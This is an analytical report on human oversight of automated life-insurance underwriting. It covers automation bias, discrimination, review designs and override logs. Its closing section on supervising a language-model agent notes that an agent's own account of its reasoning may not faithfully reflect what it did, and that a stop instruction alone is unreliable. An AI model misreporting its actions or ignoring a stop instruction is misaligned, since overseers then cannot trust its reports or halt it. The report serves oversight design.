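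The warning seems to have made little difference, because participants followed the two models equally often. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With the fair model they favoured neither, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also made them more likely to discriminate against Italians. Their own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as without one.

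Yet the participants often went against the model. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This distrust didn't protect applicants, because the participants didn't direct it at the discriminatory model in particular. In a summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

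Some features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to insurers. The participants saw six facts about each applicant, and the model had the same six, so they had no extra evidence, such as a cardiologist's letter, to prove it wrong. The generic model was also more accurate, at 92 per cent against 85 per cent in the lending task, although the researchers didn't test it on separate data. Participants who wanted to maximise their pay therefore had a reason to follow it. An underwriter may face the same conflict, since a factor can predict claims well and still be unlawful to use.

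The follow-up interviews apply more easily to underwriting. Thirteen of the professionals described how they make decisions at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a model, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

An American hiring experiment found more deference. It had 528 participants, according to OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*. They picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices came to mirror the bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason to prefer one over another and little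 to lose by accepting the suggestion. Underwriters may face a similar choice with borderline files, where loadings of 25 and 50 per cent both look defensible.

Explanations and practice don't reliably help reviewers correct a model's mistakes. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes its authors' own experiment, in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether or not it was correct. It also reports that most overrides by lenders are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged. This is worrying for insurers, because an underwriter who overrides a mortality score does nearly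 the same job as a loan officer who overrides a credit score.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. Later experiments have mostly supported the first claim. The second is harder to test and has been tested less. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show that the proposed oversight works. He was writing about governments, which citizens can't leave for a competitor. If one life insurer refuses an applicant, she can try another, but that helps her less if both buy their scores from the same reinsurer.

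### A mistake that nobody can see yet

The participants in these experiments could have learned the right answer the same afternoon, but an underwriter usually can't find out that quickly whether a score was right. The 42-year-old with high blood pressure will almost certainly be alive next year whether or not her score of 1.4 is correct, so the underwriter will learn almost nothing about the score from her case.

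Wrong refusals are even harder to learn from, because Halden never sees the claims of people it didn't insure. Kahneman and colleagues note the same problem with loan officers, who almost never find out what happened to the applicants they rejected. They argue that people develop real skill where feedback is fast and clear, as in chess or driving. Without such feedback, experience makes people more confident but not necessarily more accurate.

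Sargeant and colleagues make a related point about lending. When a model is uncertain and passes a case to a person, that person has no more information about the future than the model had, so the usual assumption that human judgement is preferable in uncertain cases is often unwarranted.

An underwriter can still catch a misread blood pressure by opening the doctor's letter. But if the model gives too much weight to a correct reading, she can challenge the score only with her own opinion, which she has never been able to check.

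### Approval in 1.2 seconds

The experiments assume that the reviewer looks at the case. In 2022, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. *CT bill would prohibit AI use by health insurers* (Villalonga-Vivoni, 2025) describes this practice, which the news organisation ProPublica uncovered. The doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 denials, the time Halden's underwriters would spend on about 133 files.

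Cigna rejected the criticism. It said the software uses no AI and only matches diagnosis codes with procedure codes. It also said the software checks bills for routine, inexpensive services after the patient has received them, so it doesn't stop anybody from getting care. Speaking more generally, the head of Connecticut's association of health plans told Villalonga-Vivoni that decisions about care remain in the "domain of humans" and that insurers rely on a human in the loop for critical ones.

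Cigna's reply is partly persuasive. A rule that a certain test isn't covered for a certain diagnosis may be right, and reading the whole medical record might not change the answer. But if so, the doctor's approval adds almost nothing, and the insurer should defend the rule itself. The reply also doesn't resolve the main concern, because no one can consider an individual patient in 1.2 seconds.

Approving denials in batches differs from automation bias, in which a doctor studies a record but gives the software's answer too much weight. Training might help with that error of judgement, but it won't help doctors who approve batches without using any judgement unless the insurer also changes the workload and the process.

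These were health claims, which are far more numerous than life insurance applications and often small. An underwriter with ten referred files a day has no reason to work this way. The risk is greater if an insurer adds human sign-off to a large volume of automatic decisions without hiring more staff. If Halden asked one underwriter to confirm all 280 of its daily automatic acceptances, she would have about a minute and a half for each, and after a few hundred healthy applicants in a row she would probably stop reading the files.

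### Discrimination that no single file shows

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. For example, a model that doesn't use applicants' ethnic origin might still set higher prices in postcodes where most residents belong to one minority. An underwriter reviewing one of those files would struggle to notice this. She has an address, a medical history and a price of €21 a month, but she doesn't know what an otherwise identical applicant elsewhere would pay, and the file probably doesn't record ethnic origin.

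*Algorithmic Bias Under the EU AI Act* (Mahajan, Agarwal and Gupta, 2025) appears to measure such gaps directly in European life and health insurance. It reports that people in the poorest fifth by income pay 5.8 per cent more than a fair benchmark for life cover and 7.2 per cent more for health cover. On a monthly premium of €20, 5.8 per cent is €1.16.

An underwriter couldn't detect a gap of that size from her daily work. Suppose premiums for broadly similar people vary with a standard deviation of 50 per cent, because their health differs. For two groups of *n* applicants, the standard error of the difference between their average premiums is

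0.5 × √(2/n)

Each group needs about 1,340 people for a gap of 5.8 per cent to equal three standard errors. An underwriter who reads ten files a day would take more than a year to read enough files, and would have to record each person's income and premium, while an analyst with the insurer's data could run the comparison in an afternoon.

These figures warrant caution. The paper describes its main data as real, with 12.4 million records of quotes, policies and claims from four insurers between 2019 and 2024. However, the datasets it cites are confidential internal ones from McKinsey and Moody's, and outsiders can get only a 100,000-row extract, with approval. The fines and the effects on insurers' capital are simulated. The abstract calls the premium gaps "preliminary results" and presents them under stress scenarios, but the discussion treats them as findings without those qualifications.

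The paper has other weaknesses. It cites a 15-year back-test, although the data cover six years. It measures bias against a 10 per cent tolerance that it attributes to regulatory guidance, but the AI Act contains no such threshold. The 5.8 and 7.2 per cent figures are best treated as unconfirmed estimates of how large such gaps might be.

Mahajan and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the gaps, whatever their exact size. They removed gender, disability and similar characteristics before training the model, but other variables acted as proxies for them. An occupation code for people who don't work added €42 to women's premiums, and a combination of urban density and deprivation added €31 in low-income postcodes. Their ensemble predicted better than their GLM but had three times the gap in error rates between groups. Human reviewers could override quotes during the day, but only the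 algorithm handled quotes at night, so Mahajan and colleagues used the night-time quotes to separate the algorithm's effect from the reviewers'. They give no figure for how much the reviewers narrowed the gap, which would have been the most useful result for judging whether review works.

People can also make disparities worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

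### When review does more harm than good

Even a reviewer who finds many errors can leave applicants worse off overall. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 40 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects half the errors, and wrongly reverses 5 per cent of the correct decisions. She removes 20 errors but adds 48, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 40 to 68.

The model gets 40 of 1,000 decisions wrong. The reviewer corrects 20 of these, but she also changes 48 of the 960 correct decisions to wrong ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises to 68.

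Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors she corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions she wrongly reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

which means that *f* has to stay below

e × c / (1 − e)

If a model gets 4 per cent of decisions wrong and a reviewer catches half of those errors, she can wrongly reverse at most 0.04 × 0.5 / 0.96, or about 2.1 per cent, of the correct decisions before she adds more errors than she removes. If she caught every error, the limit would be about 4.2 per cent, so wrongly reversing 5 per cent of the correct decisions would still do harm on balance.

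The limit depends heavily on how often the model is wrong:

| Model's error rate | Highest tolerable rate of wrongful reversal if the reviewer catches half the errors | If she catches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 4% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 25.0% |

Having a reviewer check every decision of a good model is therefore likely to do more harm than good, but the same reviewer could help a lot with a group of cases where the model is often wrong. The noise audits suggest that a limit of 2.1 per cent is hard to meet. They measured prices rather than decisions to accept or refuse, so they don't give a rate of wrongful reversal, but professionals whose prices differ by half will surely also disagree about some borderline refusals.

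The reviewer in the first section, who checked Halden's 5,000 automatic refusals, corrected 54 of the 200 wrong ones (27 per cent) and wrongly overturned 48 of the 4,800 correct ones (1 per cent). She did only slightly more good than harm, because at that correction rate she would have done more harm than good if she had wrongly overturned more than about 1.1 per cent of the correct refusals. If reinsurance terms had halved her corrections but not her mistakes, she would have done harm on balance.

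Counting errors ignores that some are worse than others. If all 1,000 decisions in the example were refusals, the 20 corrections would still outweigh the 48 new mistakes if a wrong refusal is more than 2.4 times as bad as a wrong acceptance. Many people would say it is. The insurer should then make that judgement openly, and it may find that raising the model's threshold for refusal protects the same families more consistently.

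### What a reviewer can still add

The strongest reason to keep people involved is that they can find facts the model never had. *The Danger of Keeping It Too Simple with Digital Underwriting Evidence*, by the reinsurer RGA, gives the example of 156 applicants whom an accelerated underwriting process had accepted. Once electronic health records were considered, 13 of them became refusals. That is 8 per cent, which is high enough to make review worthwhile even if the reviewer makes some mistakes.

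The example is limited because RGA assumed that the new decisions were correct and that the 13 people would die at the same rate as earlier applicants whom full underwriting had refused. Nobody will know for years whether they do. Health records could also go directly into a model, but some facts will always be too rare or too unusually worded for a model to handle, such as a letter explaining that a diagnosis belonged to the applicant's brother.

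This may also resolve an apparent conflict in the evidence. HIIG, a German research institute, concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases, whereas in the car loan experiment human underwriters did worst on complex ones. Some files are ambiguous because important facts are missing, and a person can ask for them. In others, all the facts are present but they conflict, and statistical models are good at weighing such facts consistently. Kahneman and colleagues, who are strongly critical of human judgement, still want managers to have the authority to override an algorithm in clear-cut cases.

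People can also recognise an output that makes no sense. The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare staff who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. People can also adapt when conditions change faster than a model's training data. In American car lending, automated underwriting lost its advantage after the COVID-19 pandemic began, and human underwriters outperformed it for a time.

Other reasons for review don't depend on accuracy. A woman refused insurance because of an old depression diagnosis may want someone to hear her account and take responsibility for the decision. Treating her as someone who is owed reasons has value even if the decision stays the same. But a review respects her dignity only if she knows about it and the reviewer seriously considers her case rather than spending a second on it.

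The right to contest a decision can also improve accuracy, because applicants know their own histories and are more likely to object when something in the decision is wrong. Suppose one in five contested refusals is mistaken, compared with one in 25 refusals overall. A reviewer who catches half of the mistaken contested refusals can then wrongly reverse up to 12.5 per cent of the correct ones before she adds more errors than she removes. A letter from the applicant's doctor should help her catch more than half.

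This works only for people who know they have something to contest. According to *The Shifting Rhetoric of Insurance Denial*, applicants may not understand how an insurer has categorised them, and an agent may place them in a less favourable programme without explaining why. Someone who pays €1.16 a month too much because of her postcode is unlikely to complain, so the insurer has to look for such cases in its own data.

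## Ways to arrange review so that it changes outcomes

Human review helps most where a model is often wrong or lacks important facts. The insurer decides which cases its reviewers see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that appointing competent reviewers isn't enough, because oversight also depends on which outputs reach them.

Suppose 2 per cent of all Halden Life's decisions are wrong, and 4 per cent of its automatic refusals are wrong (200 of 5,000). A full-time reviewer works about 1,600 hours a year.

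### Reading every case

Reviewing all 100,000 applications at ten minutes each would take about 16,700 hours. That is the work of about ten full-time staff and would double Halden's underwriting team. A reviewer could then correct any misread blood pressure before the applicant got an answer.

A reviewer who reads 45 files a day would see only about one wrong decision a day, and people are bad at spotting rare things. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people missed more targets when 2 per cent of images contained one than when half did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects and were quicker to answer that nothing was there. The effect on attention is probably similar for medical files, although reading one differs from searching an X-ray of a suitcase. At 45 files a day, the reviewer also has only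 about ten minutes for each, which is too short for a forty-page doctor's report. If the model is usually right, reviewers can easily add more errors than they remove.

If reviewers kept finding errors, Halden should repair the model. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) states in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be in use.

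### Reading refusals and heavy loadings

Reviewing the 5,000 automatic refusals at 30 minutes each would take 2,500 hours a year, or the work of between one and two full-time staff. Halden could also review the heaviest automatic loadings. If 3,000 applicants a year get a loading of 40 per cent or more, a ten-minute check of each would take another 500 hours.

This has reviewers check the files where a mistake hurts the applicant most, and one in 25 of those files contains an error instead of one in 50. Reviewers can't find wrong acceptances this way, or a small overcharge that affects thousands of people.

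The reviewer from the earlier example corrected 54 wrong refusals and wrongly overturned 48 correct ones. A second underwriter could improve this result by reading only the 102 refusals that the first wants to overturn. If she agreed with 80 per cent of the good corrections and 30 per cent of the bad ones, Halden would correct 43 refusals and wrongly overturn 14, for about 50 extra hours of work. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS recommends a second reader for critical decisions, either after the first or in parallel without knowing the first reader's answer. The parallel version takes more time but prevents the second reader from simply agreeing with the first.

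### Random samples

If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains no error is 0.98ⁿ. For 149 cases this is just under 5 per cent, so Halden's sample has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. At 30 minutes a case, reviewing the sample takes about 75 hours.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the same formula in its proposal to check whether staff still understand research that AI has done for them. If a quarter of the audits would fail, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of at least one failure, which then triggers closer scrutiny.

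The alarm doesn't measure the error rate, because many different rates would set it off. If only 1 per cent of Halden's decisions were wrong, a sample of 149 cases would contain an error 78 per cent of the time, and at 5 per cent it almost always would. Counting the errors helps only a little. Three errors in 149 cases suggest a rate of 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 5.8 per cent. Halden needs about 750 cases to estimate a rate near 2 per cent to within one percentage point either way, and about 3,000 to estimate it to within half a point.

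This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she notices only half of them, she must review 299 cases for the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The EDPS checklist gives 10 per cent as an example of a sampling rate. At that rate, Halden would review 7,500 automatic decisions, which would take 3,750 hours and be more work than reading every refusal. The precision of an estimate from a sample depends on the number of cases and hardly at all on the percentage sampled. Sampling acceptances and refusals separately matters more, since a random sample of 750 automatic decisions would include only about 50 refusals.

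Life insurers already have two ways to check a sample of the people they accept without a medical examination. In a random holdout, the insurer sends some of them through full underwriting before making an offer. In a post-issue audit, it obtains medical records after the policy has started. *Accelerated Underwriting: Mortality Slippage Study* (Seeman and Herzog, 2024) pooled such checks on more than 33,000 people in 30 American programmes. The checks put 81 per cent of applicants in the same risk class as the process without an examination had. The study estimated that the misclassifications would raise mortality by 12 per cent on the holdout data and 15 per cent on the audit data.

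Compared with audits, holdouts found about nine times as many people whom the quick process had treated too harshly, so an insurer that relies only on audits will mostly find customers it charged too little. A high rate of agreement can also mislead. In a later Munich Re paper, audits agreed with the original decision more often than holdouts did (86 against 77 per cent), even though the errors found by audits were costlier.

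Holdouts are unpopular because applicants who expected an answer in minutes have to give blood. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* recommends several hundred to a thousand a year, which is close to the 750 above, and criticises some insurers for imposing them without using the results to improve anything. Seeman and Herzog note that, on average, about 10 per cent of the selected applicants withdraw. If those people had something to hide, the remaining sample will make applicants look healthier than they are.

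The estimates also need a standard of comparison. According to RGA's *Hidden assumptions behind insurance mortality slippage estimates*, the usual calculation assumes that traditional underwriting gives the true mortality. Given how much underwriters disagree, some of the errors attributed to the model may be the underwriters' own. Reviewing a sample also mostly finds errors after they have taken effect, and it doesn't help people outside the sample unless the insurer looks for similar cases.

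### Referral by uncertainty

Halden could let the model decide when it is confident and refer the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with fact-checking. First, 1,501 people judged whether statements were true after seeing the AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. From the results, the researchers calculated that people should decide only when that probability was between 33 and 69 per cent.

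In a second experiment, this policy was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who decided every case with the AI's help. When the AI was confident, people did worse than if they had followed it, and they spent less time on the statement.

People probably helped partly because they could look things up, while the model had no internet access. This advantage may not last. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best policy still refers some cases to people but does only negligibly better than full automation.

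For Halden, this suggests referring files with facts that an underwriter can obtain. A refusal based on two conflicting diagnoses is a better candidate for review than one based only on a score of 4.1. If 2,000 automatic decisions a year qualify, reviewing them at 45 minutes each would take 1,500 hours.

Review triggered by low confidence scores misses mistakes that the model scores as high-confidence. When the laboratory changed its units, Halden's model might have assigned a very high score to refusing an applicant over a cholesterol reading of 193. The scores also need testing, since a vendor can print "90 per cent" beside decisions that are right 70 per cent of the time. *Beyond accuracy* warns that the scores in its own experiment describe how the software routed cases and are not validated measures of confidence.

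### Planted test cases

Airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards that the weapons were fake. An insurer can similarly put files with known errors into an underwriter's queue. This keeps her checking and measures how many errors she catches.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets the students found from 68 to 76 per cent, without a significant rise in false alarms. In another, students searched for two letters but the researchers planted only one, and the students got no better at finding the other.

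So if Halden plants only misread blood pressures, its underwriters may get no better at noticing a diagnosis that belongs to the applicant's brother. The files with planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that unrealistic images could make the airport system less effective.

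Giving each of Halden's ten underwriters one planted file a week comes to about 500 files a year, or 375 hours of review at 45 minutes each. If the underwriters catch 60 per cent of the planted errors, Halden can estimate the team's catch rate to within about four percentage points, but each individual's only to within about 14. Some planted files should contain sound decisions, because otherwise an underwriter who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

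### An independent first judgement

In one arrangement, the underwriter reads the file and records her decision before the software shows her the model's. The main argument for this is that people do badly when they see a wrong answer first. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones.

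That is good evidence of the problem, but it supports the remedy much less strongly. Making a first judgement may also make people stubborn. In a small exploratory analysis of 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, after allowing for whether each answer was right. An underwriter who has written down "refuse" may resist a correct suggestion to accept.

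If the method lengthens the review of each refusal from 30 to 45 minutes, Halden will spend another 1,250 hours a year on reviews. The method also produces disagreements without showing who is right, so a third person has to settle them or ask for more evidence. It fails if the reviewer works from a summary that already suggests the answer.

### Tests on groups, and appeals

Group-level fairness tests compare refusals, prices or errors across groups of applicants. They can reveal a postcode effect that no single file shows. At two weeks each quarter, they take an analyst about 300 hours a year. The sampling results can also be compared by group. When Seeman and Herzog divided theirs by sex, they found over 1.25 times as much extra mortality from misclassification among men as among women.

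A group test can't identify which people the insurer treated wrongly. It can also miss errors that cancel out, for instance if the model unfairly refuses some people with diabetes and accepts others it should have refused. Results for small groups are also unreliable. When a group's result looks suspicious, Halden should read a sample of files from that group.

Appeals let applicants choose which decisions are reviewed. Suppose 300 refused applicants appeal and one in five is right. If each appeal takes an hour to review, Halden spends five hours for every wrong refusal among them, compared with 12.5 hours when it reads all 5,000 cases. The EDPS wants appeals to be easy to make and their lessons to reach whoever maintains the system, but it gives no figures on how many errors appeals correct. Appeals will almost never reveal that somebody paid too little, and they miss people who don't know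 they have a case.

| Arrangement | Best at finding | Hours a year at Halden | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | Obvious errors in any file | 16,700 | Attention fades when errors are rare |
| Refusals and heavy loadings | Wrong refusals | 3,000 | Misses wrong acceptances and small overcharges |
| Random sample of 750 acceptances | Errors nobody expected | 375 | Mostly too late for those affected |
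| Referral by uncertainty | Missing or conflicting facts | 1,500 | Confident errors |
| Planted cases | Reviewers who have stopped checking | 375 | Trains only for the errors planted |
| First judgement on refusals | Deference to the model | 1,250 extra | Underwriters' own inconsistency |
| Group tests | Patterns across many files | 300 | Can't identify individual errors |
| Appeals | Facts the applicant knows | 300 | People who don't appeal |

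Halden could combine review of refusals and heavy loadings with the sample, planted cases, group tests and appeals in about 4,350 hours. This would need fewer than three full-time staff and cover more kinds of error than a hurried review of everything, which would need ten. These figures exclude medical evidence and software.

### What an override log can show

An override log should record what the model proposed, what the reviewer decided and why, how long she took, and which version of the model was running. It has to include the cases where she agreed, so that the overrides can be compared with them.

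People usually look first at the override rate. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, suggests tracking it because a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The police may have been deferring to the system, or the recommendations may have been mostly good.

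An override rate does not show whether review corrects errors. Suppose two underwriters each review 1,000 refusals, 40 of them wrong, and each overrides 40. If one corrects every error and the other overturns 40 sound refusals, both have an override rate of 4 per cent. A rate of 20 per cent is just as ambiguous, since the model may be poor or the underwriter may be replacing sound decisions with her own preferences.

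*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. This conclusion is sound only once the reviewer has seen enough cases. If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer has a 36 per cent chance of finding no errors in 50 files because there are none to find, but that chance is almost zero with 500 files. A target for overrides wouldn't help, because reviewers could meet it by changing borderline loadings.

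To interpret the override rate, Halden has to find out whether the overrides were right. Claims will take too long to show this. If 102 people whom the reviewer accepted each have a 0.5 per cent chance of dying in a year, Halden should expect one death every two years. Halden can instead have a second underwriter assess 40 overrides and 40 confirmed decisions each month, without showing her which are which, and obtain new medical evidence where she and the reviewer disagree.

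Time per case is easier to measure. If the median time for a forty-page file is 40 seconds, reviewers aren't reading it, but a long time may only mean that a reviewer left the file open while away. A more informative measure is whether reviewers spend longer on complicated files than on simple ones.

Halden can learn from differences between reviewers if it assigns files at random. If two underwriters each review 500 similar files, and one overrides 2 per cent while the other overrides 9 per cent, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and at least one of them needs attention. IMDA recommends looking for such outliers. But the outlier may be the only reviewer who opens the medical records, so Halden should check her decisions before correcting her.

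### When an agent prepares the file

Suppose Halden gives its referrals to a language-model agent. The agent requests doctors' reports, reads them, writes a summary, and drafts a decision and a letter. The underwriter approves the result.

Doctors who approve AI-drafted patient messages do a similar kind of review. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of them with planted errors. The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

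Review can still catch many errors. *For the record*, a survey of such tools in healthcare, reports that review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. For example, an underwriter can't tell from a fluent summary that the agent skipped a page.

She therefore needs more than the summary:

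- the original documents, with a link from each statement to its page;
- a list of what the agent asked for, what arrived, and which pages it couldn't read;
- any evidence that conflicts with the proposed decision;
- a record of the agent's actions, including the messages it sent and the data it changed.

The last item is new with agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that supervising agents requires a record of their actions, while a record of predictions may be enough for a scoring model. An agent's own account of its reasoning is a poor substitute because, as IMDA warns, it may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

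IMDA also wants approval requests to be short, since people won't read long logs, but reviewers still need the source documents. Halden could show one page with links to them and require underwriters to read the full file for every refusal and for a random tenth of the other cases. Its underwriters already have 45 minutes per file, which is enough for a full reading. The danger is that Halden treats the agent as a reason to cut that time to ten minutes.

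### Stopping an agent

Staff can stop a scoring model between applications, but an agent may be partway through hundreds when they stop it. If each of Halden's 100 daily referrals stays open for 15 working days while the agent waits for evidence, 1,500 files are in progress at any time. At ten minutes per file, the ten underwriters would need 250 hours in total, or more than three working days each, to work out where every file stands.

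Whoever stops the agent must first withdraw its access to email, medical databases and the policy system, because an instruction to stop isn't reliable enough. For risky actions, IMDA prefers fixed controls on tools to written instructions. Halden must also hold letters waiting to go out, stop any other agents still working from this one's output, and identify which actions to reverse. A draft loading is easy to correct, but Halden can't recall a message that disclosed a diagnosis to the wrong doctor, so the agent should need approval before it sends medical information.

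IMDA recommends denying an action by default when the approval process fails, for instance because no supervisor is available. In insurance, this has to mean blocking the agent's action, such as issuing a policy or sending a refusal. If the software instead treated "denied" as a refusal of cover, applicants would be turned down because the approval process failed. The file should stay open and go to an underwriter, with its documents and a list of the steps already taken, so that the underwriter can finish it without the agent.
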